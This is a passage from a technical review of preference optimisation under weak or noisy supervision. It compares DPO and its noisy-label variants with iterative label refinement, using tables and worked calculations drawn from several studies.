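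*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiments, in which models were trained to prefer safe answers with up to 40% of the labels flipped, then tested on clean data. DPO's win rate dropped markedly, and cDPO, rDPO and IPO also did worse under heavy noise. The paper's own method, ShaPO, did better than these at every flip rate. In some updates, ShaPO first shifts a small set of safety-related parameters in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to do well despite the shift. This should make the model's behaviour less sensitive to the erratic updates that conflicting labels cause.

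One version of ShaPO did best, but it used a separate reward model trained on the same public dataset. Flipping the training labels did not affect that reward model, so it could restore information that the other methods had lost. The version of ShaPO without a reward model gives a fairer comparison with those methods.

Even without added flips, Yang and colleagues found that rDPO had a win rate of 82% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 69% for DPO. Errors already in the data may explain the difference. But rDPO also makes larger updates than DPO at the same $\beta$, so some of its advantage could come from moving the model further rather than from resisting noise. cDPO, which makes smaller updates, reached only 59%.

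### Errors that depend on the answer

All these calculations assume random errors. A correction based on the overall flip rate can't remove systematic ones.

Suppose the worse answer is the longer one in 20% of pairs. Labellers get 60% of those pairs wrong but only 10% of the others, so their overall error rate is 20%. A developer who knows this rate exactly would apply rDPO with $e=0.2$, which in effect divides the signal by 0.6.

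| Kind of pair | Error rate | Signal in the labels | Signal after the correction | Signal in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer is longer | 60% | −0.2 | −0.33 | 1 |
| All others | 10% | 0.8 | 1.33 | 1 |

The correction divides by a positive number, so it cannot change a sign. The labels still favour the worse answer whenever it is longer, and the correction strengthens that preference. With more comparisons, the model would only learn the mistaken pattern more reliably.

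Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold when flip rates differ between comparisons, with the average rate in place of $e$. That can be true only if the higher rates are unrelated to anything the model can recognise. Here the average is far below one half, but most labels for one recognisable kind of pair are wrong.

A developer who knew both error rates could correct each kind of pair separately. But the developer can't estimate these rates from the comparisons alone, because someone who really preferred the longer answer in 60% of such pairs would produce the same labels. Telling the two cases apart requires some correct labels for each kind of pair. Held-out comparisons from the same labellers would not help, since a model would score well on them by copying the labellers' mistakes. Discarding labels that the model assigns low probability could do harm, because once the model has learned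 to favour length, those labels are the correct ones.

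## The direct test by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt

A weak supervisor will usually make mistakes in both demonstrations and comparisons, but most of the experiments so far made only one of them unreliable. Ye and colleagues finetuned models on unreliable demonstrations and then ran DPO on unreliable comparisons. They knew the correct answers to most of the tasks, so they could measure true accuracy after each stage.

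### A small model as the supervisor

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt split each training set in half. They finetuned a small pretrained model on the correct answers in the first half, then had it answer the prompts in the second. They used its answers, including the wrong ones, as demonstrations for a larger model, the student.

A second copy of the small model acted as the judge and supplied the comparisons. The researchers gave it an output layer for choosing between two answers and trained it to pick the correct one, using prompts from the first half of the data. Each training pair contained the correct answer and a lower-quality one written by one of ten versions of the demonstrator saved during its training.

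During DPO, however, the judge chose between two answers by the student. If it had partly learned to recognise the wording of reference answers, that knowledge would have been useless or misleading. The judge also came from the same pretrained model as the demonstrator, so it may have failed to detect some of the mistakes that the student had copied, though its training on the demonstrator's bad answers should have helped it to detect other mistakes.

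The experiments used three openly available models: Google's Gemma 2B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The number before each "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Measure of success | Student's scores from SFT onwards (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Share of correct final answers | 35–39% |
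| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Share of correct final answers | 66–72% |
| BIRD: questions to turn into database queries | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Share of queries that return the right result | 36–44% |
| SaferPaca: ordinary instructions mixed with unsafe requests | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer to a reference answer | 59–67% |

The ranges in the last column include scores under iterative label refinement (ILR), the researchers' alternative to DPO. ILR uses comparisons to replace bad demonstrations. On SaferPaca, unsafe requests made up 5% of the training examples but 48% of the test questions, so the score depends heavily on whether the student refuses them.

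In each round of DPO, the student wrote six answers to every prompt in the second half of the data. The researchers arranged these in three pairs, had the judge label the pairs, and kept the 15% of labels the judge was most confident in. They trained the student on those labels, and the updated student wrote the answers for the next round. This gave DPO a better chance than a single fixed set of pairs would have, because mistakes that appeared during training could enter the next round's comparisons.

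### What SFT and DPO achieved

In all four settings, SFT made the student more accurate than the supervisor whose answers it had learned from. Burns and colleagues had found the same for tasks with short answers, and these experiments extend the finding to worked solutions, database queries and general instructions. But students finetuned on correct demonstrations did much better still, so the weak demonstrations had brought out only part of what the students could do, leaving plenty of room for DPO to improve them.

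DPO on the judge's comparisons then produced little or no improvement in any of the four settings, and sometimes made the student worse. Ye and colleagues give detailed figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, where the student's accuracy after SFT was about 36%. They also tried three losses designed for noisy labels and two variants of DPO that obtain their pairs differently.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
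|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| sDPO | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| wsDPO | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |

All six methods left the student less accurate after four rounds than after one, whereas ILR raised its accuracy to 37.9%. The differences after the first round are too small to rank the methods, since the researchers put the uncertainty of a one-round DPO result at about 0.3 points. DPO's decline of 1.8 points is clearer, but modest. In the paper's main chart for the same student, DPO stays at about 35% or above, so the table probably comes from a run with different settings, perhaps a different $\beta$.

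Two variants of DPO, sDPO and wsDPO, test whether memorised mistakes caused the failure. DPO used the same prompts as SFT, so both answers in a pair could repeat a memorised mistake, and comparing them couldn't correct it. In sDPO, two models finetuned on separate parts of the demonstrations write the answers, which makes it easier to avoid prompts that a model has seen. In wsDPO, the judge compares a new answer with the original demonstration. Neither variant stopped the decline, and sDPO had the largest decline of any method, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause.

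### Noisy-label losses and systematic errors

IPO, cDPO and rDPO did not solve the problem either. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the judge's errors were systematic, while the theory behind cDPO and rDPO assumes labels are flipped at random. The unreliable demonstrations may also have contributed, since none of these losses corrects mistakes learned during SFT.

The ranking of the methods fits the explanation based on systematic errors. rDPO, which magnifies any mistaken pattern in the comparisons, scored below DPO in every round. cDPO weakens the signal, which helps if the labels are often wrong, and it lost only 0.6 points between the first round and the fourth. The ranking was reversed in the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, where labels were flipped at random.

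The reported experiments do not include a random-error control, which would have made the explanation easier to test. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt could have flipped oracle labels at random as often as the judge was wrong. If DPO had worked well on those labels, the pattern of the judge's errors would have been to blame, whereas if it had failed, the number of errors would have been enough to explain the result. A gap of about one percentage point between two losses is a poor substitute for this control.

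### Replacing the bad labels with good ones

Ye and colleagues replaced some of the labels with correct ones, again on GSM8K, to find out which labels were responsible. DPO improved the student when it used oracle labels instead of the judge's, even though SFT had used the same flawed demonstrations.

In another run, the researchers discarded the wrong demonstrations before SFT and kept the oracle labels for DPO. DPO improved that student too, and was more effective than it had been after SFT on the flawed demonstrations.

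| Demonstrations used for SFT | DPO with the judge's comparisons | DPO with oracle comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All of the small model's answers | Little or no gain | A gain |
| Only its correct answers | Not tested | A larger gain |

Clean comparisons hardly helped in the experiment by Devanathan and colleagues. In this test, the same student and training method produced a gain once the comparisons were correct, so the quality of the comparisons mattered.

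Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt did not test DPO on the judge's comparisons after SFT on correct demonstrations, which would have shown how much the demonstrations mattered. The comparisons should work better in that setting if DPO fails partly because SFT has left many errors to repair, but should still fail if they are too poor to learn from. Even this test would be confounded, because keeping only the small model's correct answers leaves fewer examples and mostly easier problems.

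Even with oracle comparisons, the student was still far from solving every problem. After four rounds, the largest gain was at most about 10% of its accuracy after SFT, or under 4 percentage points. One reason may be that an oracle that checks final answers can separate two answers only when exactly one is right. If the student had a 36% chance of solving each problem, 46% of pairs would contain exactly one right answer. The share would be lower if it always solved some problems and never solved others. On a problem that the student never solves, checking the final answer cannot identify a better answer for DPO to reinforce.

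### Varying the penalty

Ye and colleagues next varied the regularisation strength $\beta$. They tried seven values from 0.01 to 10, with four rounds of DPO at each. They ran the whole series once with comparisons from the judge, once with comparisons from the oracle, and once with an equal mixture of the two.

Smaller values of $\beta$ consistently worked better when the comparisons came from the oracle. When they came from the judge, small values made the student worse than it had been after SFT, and only a narrow range of larger values improved it. A small $\beta$ generally did more harm when the comparisons were less reliable.

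The mixture is a useful intermediate case because, if the oracle's half is chosen at random, the error rate on every kind of pair is half the judge's. In the earlier example, labellers were wrong on 60% of the pairs whose worse answer was longer. In the mixture, 30% of the labels on those pairs would be wrong, so most would favour the better answer. No kind of pair can have more wrong labels than right ones in such a mixture, although some kinds will still have a weaker signal than others.

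The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how far one round of DPO moved the student from the SFT model at three of the values of $\beta$. With oracle comparisons, the students that moved further also gained more.

The sweep qualifies the paper's claim that DPO fails to improve on SFT under unreliable supervision. Training on the judge's comparisons improved the student slightly at a well-chosen $\beta$, but most other values didn't help or made the student worse. A developer would need some correct answers to find a good value. Burns and colleagues had the same difficulty with early stopping.

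### The argument about regularisation

Ye and colleagues argue from the sweep that DPO cannot both resist bad comparisons and repair bad SFT. When the judge's comparisons are unreliable, $\beta$ must be large to keep the student from overoptimising. But a large $\beta$ also prevents the large changes needed to repair the errors the student learned from the demonstrator during SFT.

Experiments directly support the need for a large $\beta$, but only with one student on one task. The reason for it is less certain. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt hypothesise that it is overoptimisation and support this with measurements of accuracy and KL divergence, but those measurements don't show whether the judge's scores kept rising as accuracy fell.

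DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) reports that DPO and its variant SimPO lowered scores on most reasoning-heavy tests, including GSM8K, while the chosen answers became less probable. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 20%. If training cuts the chosen answer to 10% and the rejected one to 1%, the difference in their log-ratios to the reference model rises from 0 to 2.3, so the loss falls. Meanwhile, the total probability of the answers that nobody compared rises from 60% to 89%.

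A small $\beta$ would leave more room for this kind of drift, so it could explain some of the damage, though not all, because small values worked best when the comparisons came from the oracle.

Repeated rounds can stop helping even when the labels are correct. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports five iterations of DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, with exact checks of the final answers as labels. The researchers selected the model from the first iteration for GSM8K and from the fourth for MATH, a set of competition problems. The decline between rounds on GSM8K in the table may therefore reflect repeated DPO as well as the judge's mistakes.

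The claim that repairing SFT requires large changes is the weakest part of the argument. Its main support is the finding that students changed more when oracle comparisons helped them more, but how much a student has to change depends on the kind of errors it makes.

Suppose a student gives the correct final answer 36% of the time and better training could raise this to 54%. The table shows two ways this could happen, considering only the probabilities of right and wrong final answers.

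| Student before the repair | Change | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 36% chance of solving every problem | The chance rises to 54% on every problem | 0.07 |
| Has a 1% chance on some problems and a much higher chance on others | On a fifth of all problems, the chance rises from 1% to 91% | 0.78 |

The second repair needs more than ten times the divergence for the same gain in accuracy. Such a repair is necessary if SFT has made the student confident in its mistakes, as a systematic error in the demonstrations might. If the student is merely unsure, a small shift could improve accuracy a lot. The researchers also scored the students with beam search, which looks for a highly probable answer instead of drawing one at random. Under beam search, even a slight change can turn a wrong answer into a right one if the correct answer was already a close second.

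A large $\beta$ restrains the student because, under the DPO loss, it makes each pair's influence on training shrink faster as the student comes to favour the chosen answer. With $\beta$ at 10, a pair's weight falls from 50% to 5% once the difference in log-ratios has grown by 0.3, whereas with $\beta$ at 0.1 the difference must grow by 30.

Several rounds of DPO might still add up to a large change, even if each round makes a small one. If each round multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 and measured its penalty from the model the previous round produced, four rounds would multiply the odds by about 5. But Ye and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the student near the SFT model, which would rule this out. Updating the reference model each round might not help anyway, because a judge's systematic mistakes would accumulate in the same way.

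The argument therefore explains why DPO gains so little under weak supervision, but does not prove that the gain must be zero. How much DPO can gain at an intermediate $\beta$ depends on how misleading the comparisons are and how confident the student is in its errors. In this experiment, the best compromise brought a small improvement. A better judge, or a student with fewer mistakes to unlearn, would make the compromise easier.

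### The choice of comparisons and the size of the updates

Keeping only the 15% of comparisons that the judge labelled most confidently raised the student's GSM8K accuracy after one round of DPO from 32% to 36%. This 4-point gain is larger than DPO's decline over the next three rounds, and larger than any difference between the losses in the table. The choice of comparisons may matter more here than the choice of DPO version.

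The abstract of *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports an even more favourable result, that training on a subset of a weak model's most confident labels worked substantially better than training on all the available human labels. That study was about matching human preferences, which a weak model may judge better than it judges mathematics. A weak model can also be very confident in a systematic error, and selecting its confident labels would then concentrate the error. On GSM8K the filter evidently did more good than harm, so it can't be what made DPO fail.

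DPO had little data to train on. The second half of GSM8K's training set contains about 4,000 prompts, so generating three pairs for each and keeping 15% of them yields fewer than 2,000 comparisons per round. If DPO used the same batch size as SFT, one round consisted of about 120 updates at most.

Each of those updates was also small. The DPO learning rate was 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate for SFT on the same model. Both stages used optimisers that rescale the gradients, so the learning rate largely determines how far an update moves the parameters. By a rough estimate, one round of DPO could move them only about one two-hundredth as far as SFT could, whatever the value of $\beta$. In both stages the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which often requires a higher learning rate than training the whole model.

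Low learning rates are normal for DPO, and *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* settled on one ten times lower than the one here. The rate here was also high enough for DPO to change the student, since training on all the comparisons reduced its accuracy by several points in one round. But Ye and colleagues varied $\beta$ without reporting a similar search over learning rates, so part of the limit they attribute to the penalty may come from the size and number of the updates. A higher rate might have produced larger gains with oracle comparisons, or with a large $\beta$, but it might equally have worsened the damage from the judge's mistakes.

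### Other models and other forms of preference optimisation

The diagnosis is based on experiments in which Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B. Tests with other models support the claim that label quality matters but suggest that a weak judge's comparisons are not always harmful.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, using 2,302 GSM8K problems that the model already solved in every sampled attempt. The labels therefore ranked answers by qualities other than correctness.

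| Source of the comparisons | Accuracy on GSM8K test problems |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 67.8% |
| Random labels | 67.7% |
| The model itself | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, a much larger model | 75.5% |

Comparisons from the stronger judge produced by far the largest gain. The model's own judgements still helped slightly, although they tended to disagree with the larger model's. Unlike the students of Ye and colleagues, this model had not first learned a weaker model's mistakes through SFT, so DPO had fewer mistakes to correct.

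The starting model also mattered. When the researchers repeated the test on the version of Qwen3-1.7B that had already been through further training, it began at 84.3% and stayed within half a point of that with either judge. Good comparisons may add little if earlier training has already produced most of the gains they can offer.

Small gains from DPO are therefore not a reliable sign of bad labels. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that writes sonnets, scored by how closely its text matches the original poems. DPO raised the score from about 42 by 0.19 with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, DPO never improved on SFT. The researchers attribute these results to the small model and dataset, and in the last case also to the repeated prompts.

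*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) also found that adding DPO after SFT helped, even though the comparisons were noisy. The study used OPT-350M, a very small model from Meta. DPO alone did worse than SFT, which the researchers attribute partly to misleading comparisons and partly to less training. Because the model is so small and the two training runs were so unequal, the study is only slight evidence against the idea that DPO fails in general.

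What SFT teaches may also affect how well the second stage works. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision. The model learned substantially only if its SFT demonstrations had included explicit reasoning, not just final answers, and it learned most if it had also received extra pretraining on relevant text. Two student models with the same accuracy after SFT might therefore respond differently to the same weak supervision.

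Ye and colleagues used DPO because it needs little compute and is stable, and they acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to training with a separate reward model and PPO. PPO would face the same conflict if its reward model learned the judge's systematic errors, since it also relies on a KL penalty. But PPO updates the model differently and keeps scoring new answers, so a sweep over $\beta$ with DPO can't be used to predict the best compromise for PPO.

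The result also does not apply to every use of DPO on weak data. In their smaller study with hurried human labellers, Ye and colleagues found that DPO improved the student before its performance levelled off. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from DPO on pairs of weak answers, even though SFT on the better answer in each pair made the same models worse. Its DPO runs started from models that had already been through competent finetuning, so DPO did not have to correct for earlier finetuning on weak demonstrations.

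## Using comparisons to correct the demonstrations

DPO helped little under weak supervision because the penalty that limited the harm from bad comparisons also limited how much DPO could correct the model after SFT. Ye and colleagues therefore propose using the comparisons earlier, to correct the demonstrations. In their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), models write new answers to the training prompts and the judge decides which should replace existing demonstrations. The developer then repeats SFT on the corrected dataset, without any preference optimisation.

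### One round, step by step

A round begins with a set of demonstrations, some of them wrong. The developer splits the set in half and finetunes a separate copy of the pretrained model on each half. Each model then generates one answer to every prompt in the half it was not finetuned on.

Splitting the data in half and training a model on each half guards against memorised errors, which a model tends to repeat on its own training prompts. The model trained on the other half has not seen the answers to those prompts and must generate its own. But the split does not protect against an error that appears throughout both halves, because both models can learn it as a rule.

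Next, the judge compares each new answer with the demonstration it might replace. This step protects good demonstrations from worse replacements. In the experiments with model judges, the prompt presented one answer as the judge's own and the other as a proposal from "another model", then asked whether the judge would accept the proposal. The researchers randomised which answer took which role.

ILR replaces at most a share $\alpha$ of the dataset in each round, starting where the judge most confidently prefers the new answer. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.15, at least 40% of the original demonstrations remain after four rounds. The cap keeps out doubtful replacements and prevents model-written answers from quickly making up most of the dataset.

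Finally, the developer trains a new model on the corrected data, starting from the pretrained model. This discards whatever earlier models learned from demonstrations that ILR has since replaced. Training also doesn't keep the new model close to a reference model, so it can differ from the old one as much as needed to fit the data.

A wrong comparison can do only limited damage in a single round, because it replaces one demonstration with a worse one. Unlike preference optimisation, this training never maximises the judge's score directly. But the effects of the judge's preferences can still build up over several rounds. If the judge favours long answers, the replacements will be longer than average, and the next models will learn to write longer answers.

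### How accurate the judge has to be

Ye and colleagues argue that the comparisons will improve the dataset as long as the judge is right more than half the time. A simple calculation, not in their paper, shows when this holds.

Let $a$ be the share of old demonstrations that are correct and $b$ the share of new answers that are correct, and suppose the two are independent. The judge's choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of the two answers is correct, and in those cases it picks the correct one with probability $q$. If ILR accepted every choice the judge made, the share of correct demonstrations would change by

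$$b(1-a)\,q \;-\; a(1-b)(1-q).$$

The first term counts wrong demonstrations that the judge replaces with correct answers, and the second counts correct demonstrations that it replaces with wrong ones. The change is positive when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

The judge's odds of being right must exceed the odds that an old demonstration is correct divided by the odds that a new answer is correct.

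| Old demonstrations correct ($a$) | New answers correct ($b$) | Accuracy the judge must exceed | Change in correct demonstrations if the judge is right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 40% | 45% | +10 points |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | +7 points |
| 60% | 40% | 69% | −2 points |
| 80% | 40% | 86% | −12 points |

A judge who is right more than half the time is good enough if the new answers are at least as accurate as the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are more accurate, the judge has to be better too, because a random swap is more likely to lose a correct answer than to gain one. In the first round, the new answers could plausibly be at least as accurate through weak-to-strong generalisation, since the student models of Ye and colleagues outperformed their supervisors after SFT. However, the models that write the new answers are trained on only half the data, so they may be somewhat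 less accurate than those students. In later rounds the demonstrations improve, so the judge needs to be more accurate unless the new answers improve as much.

The cap makes the change smaller. Suppose that in the first row the judge picks the new answer half the time when both answers are right or both are wrong. It would then accept new answers for 51% of the prompts, and a cap of 15% would reduce the gain from 10 points to 3 if the judge's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy. If its confident choices are more accurate than the rest, the gain will be larger. The best $\alpha$ therefore depends on how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as its confidence falls.

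Independence is an optimistic assumption, because some problems are hard for both the demonstrator and the models. In the extreme case for the first row, the models solve every problem the demonstrator solved, plus another 5% of all problems. Then only 5% of pairs contain exactly one correct answer, and the gain before the cap falls from 10 points to 3.

An average also hides systematic errors. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on most problems but only 40% of the time on problems about percentages. With $a$ and $b$ as in the first row, the demonstrations about percentages would get 2 points worse while the others improved by 21. The next models would learn from both changes. ILR therefore does not solve the problem that made the noisy-label losses fail, although it limits how much can change in one round.

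### Results with a model as the judge

The table sets ILR against DPO on GSM8K, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B, which had an accuracy of about 36% after SFT.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR led in every round, by almost 4 points in the fourth. Its improvement over SFT was modest, at about 2.5 points in the third round, its best. Its score fell in the fourth round, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the judge's mistakes had begun to accumulate. A developer without correct answers could not have known that the third round was the best place to stop.

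ILR achieved this with fewer judgements. It needs one comparison per prompt in each round, whereas the DPO runs used three. Ye and colleagues also report that ILR consistently outperformed DPO on their other tasks.

ILR and DPO differ in more than how they use the comparisons. Each ILR round includes full SFT runs at a learning rate a hundred times that of DPO, so ILR could change the student far more. But retraining alone doesn't explain the gain. In one control, the researchers replaced demonstrations with model-written answers without consulting the judge, and the models got worse. The models improved when the researchers used the judge's comparisons, even though those comparisons were flawed.

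### Replacing labels without a judge

That control is puzzling at first because, in the simple calculation, replacing every demonstration changes the share of correct ones by $b-a$, which would be a small gain if the new answers are more accurate. They may not have been more accurate, because the models had trained on only half the data. What a model learns from a dataset may also depend on more than accuracy. A model's mistakes are easy for a copy of the same model to learn, and its answers are less varied than the ones they replace.

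Training on generated data can make models worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied how selecting among the generated examples prevents it. They trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a task for which a program can measure the error of any answer. The transformer got 20% of problems right to within 1%. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on its answers. Even with 10 million answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, the new models did worse than the original.

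The generator's output nevertheless contained much better answers. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right only 19% of the time. It lacked a way to pick out the good ones. A perfect filter on its ordinary answers nearly doubled the accuracy of the next model. An imperfect filter also helped, and the next model began to outperform the generator when the filter removed about half of the wrong answers and kept every correct one.

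Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when a filter is good enough, in a simplified problem with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let the filter keep correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

which is the point at which the filter keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. A filter that keeps 65% of the correct labels and 35% of the wrong ones can cope with a generator that is wrong up to 65% of the time. ILR faces a different condition because it does not throw a prompt away when the new answer fails. The old demonstration stays, so the judge's mistakes cost more when that demonstration was good.

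A more capable model can be a worse filter for training data. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write news summaries and tried three ways of choosing which ones to train on. Choosing those that best matched professionally written summaries worked best. A Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on the summaries it chose worked no better than training on randomly chosen ones. Llama-2's own choices worked better than Llama-3's, apparently because they favoured articles that were easy to learn from. For ILR, this means that a developer can't pick a judge only by how well it performs the task.

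A biased filter also causes difficulty when training continues for many rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining in linear regression, where whether filtering improves the model in the short term depends on the amount of synthetic data and on how biased and selective the filter is. Linear regression is far simpler than a language model, but the analysis is a reason to check ILR after each round instead of assuming that more rounds are better.

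Some methods refine labels using only what the strong model has already learned. The developer shows it several weakly labelled examples and has it write new answers to the prompts. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its framework, the new labels retain some error however much data is used. The paper assumes that the strong model has learned many "concepts", or ways of answering, and infers from the weak examples which one the developer wants. Unless the examples rule out every other concept, some of the new labels will come from the wrong one. Direct SFT on the weak labels also leaves a permanent error in this framework. The proof doesn't cover ILR, whose comparisons supply information that neither the pretrained model nor the weak demonstrations contain.

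A more recent method does correct labels successfully without a judge. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding a solution when its final answer matches the label. Their Online Label Refinement replaces a label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold. The share of solutions reaching the most common answer must have risen during training, and the current most common answer must have held that position in more earlier passes through the data than any other answer.

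They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced some of the labels with incorrect text that the model was unlikely to write. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | With label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 |

Such labels waste training effort but do not reward wrong answers. In a harder test, Yang and colleagues used the model's own wrong answers as the false labels, and refinement still raised scores by an average of 3.9 points across the noise levels.

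These results are compatible with the failure of unjudged replacement in the ILR experiments, since agreement among many solutions acts as a filter. This filter works because a program can check whether two final answers match. The correct labels that remained also improved the model's general ability, which helped it on the mislabelled problems. The supporting proof assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label. If the model shares the supervisor's error, that error will be the most common answer and the method will confirm it. The same group has since built the method into a training framework, which Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *DE-Venus*. The framework can write accepted corrections into the dataset for the next training run, much as ILR does.

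### Hurried people as demonstrators and judges

Ye and colleagues also tested ILR with people under time pressure. Participants had one to two minutes to write a demonstration for each of 1,000 instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. The study ran for two rounds with $\alpha$ at 0.1, so ILR could replace at most 100 demonstrations per round.

In both rounds, participants preferred the model's answer to the original human one with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the instructions. In one case, a person had misunderstood the machine-learning term "random forest", and a participant replaced the explanation with a more accurate and detailed one from the model. The model had learned from the participants' rushed answers and sometimes wrote better ones, which is weak-to-strong generalisation that people could see for themselves.

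Participants chose fewer model answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may have become too complex for people to judge with confidence, or that the models were not improving enough to keep beating the demonstrations. They propose combining the two answers when each is partly right, which ILR cannot currently do.

Ye and colleagues note that DPO's early gains in this study resemble their own results with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. People in a hurry may therefore be much better at comparing answers than at writing them, as one would expect if judging is easier than doing.

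The time limits may have caused some of that advantage. Someone who types 40 words a minute can write at most 80 words in two minutes, however much they know, while a minute is long enough to read two short answers. The demonstrations may therefore have been poor because people lacked typing time as well as knowledge. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a time limit may not reproduce the errors people make when a task is beyond their ability, and suggest competition mathematics or harder programming as a closer test. On such tasks, the comparisons might be as unreliable as the demonstrations.

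### Best-of-n finetuning and expert iteration

ILR belongs to an older family of methods that turn judgements into training examples. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model generates $n$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Finetuning on the chosen answers teaches the model to produce similar ones without the extra sampling. *AlpacaFarm* calls this expert iteration, although the name usually implies repeating the process with the improved model.

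| | Expert iteration | ILR |
|---|---|---|
| New answers per prompt | Several, from the current model | One, from a model that has not trained on that prompt |
| What the judge decides | Which new answer is best | Whether the new answer is better than the old demonstration |
| If all the new answers are bad | The least bad one may enter the data | The old demonstration can stay |

The more answers a judge chooses from, the more easily its mistakes enter the data. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong in a way that the reward model scores above any correct answer. The chance that one of these wrong answers wins is 28% with 16 answers and almost certain with 1,024. ILR avoids this by proposing only one answer per prompt, though selecting the 15% of choices with the highest confidence has some of the same effect. But it also gives up the chance to find a rare correct answer to a hard problem.

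*AlpacaFarm* compared several of these methods, starting from the same SFT model. The table shows how often judges preferred each method's answers to those of a fixed OpenAI model.

| Method | Simulated labels and evaluation | Human labels and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| More SFT, on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
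| Best of 1,024 answers, with no further training | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |

In *AlpacaFarm*, preference optimisation clearly beat imitating the best answers, the opposite of the ILR result. With human labels, expert iteration was barely better than SFT, and further SFT on preferred answers made the model worse. An answer can win a comparison against another model answer without being good enough to imitate. The SFT model in *AlpacaFarm* also hadn't been trained on deliberately weak demonstrations, so corrected demonstrations had less to fix.

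*Echo Chamber* (2025) also found that expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO for small models trained on mathematics. One model reached 60% on GSM8K after PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. The disadvantage of imitation therefore extends beyond settings with noisy human preferences.

Ye and colleagues did not compare ILR with best-of-$n$ finetuning or expert iteration. We therefore don't know how much of its advantage over DPO comes from protecting good demonstrations and how much from using comparisons to choose what to imitate. A fair test would start each method afresh from the same pretrained model and use the same judge and number of comparisons.

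### The cost of starting again

Each round of ILR trains two models on half the data and one on all of it, which together take as much compute as two full SFT runs. Only the half-data models are needed to continue, so a developer who doesn't want to evaluate every round can postpone the full run until the end. Four rounds would then take the compute of five full SFT runs, plus one new answer and one comparison for each prompt in every round.

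Ye and colleagues do not report how much compute they used, but they must have needed little for GSM8K. With about 4,000 prompts, a full round of ILR takes roughly 500 updates. DPO takes at most about 120 updates but requires six new answers per prompt, while ILR requires one.

Restarting from the pretrained model is a bigger burden at the scale of Tülu 3, which has about a million demonstrations. The developer also has to repeat any later training, such as reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. If people are the judges, each round has to wait for them to read a new set of answers. For the 1,000 instructions in the human study, one round of comparisons would take 8 to 17 hours of work, and writing the demonstrations would take 17 to 33 hours.

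### Critiques in place of labels

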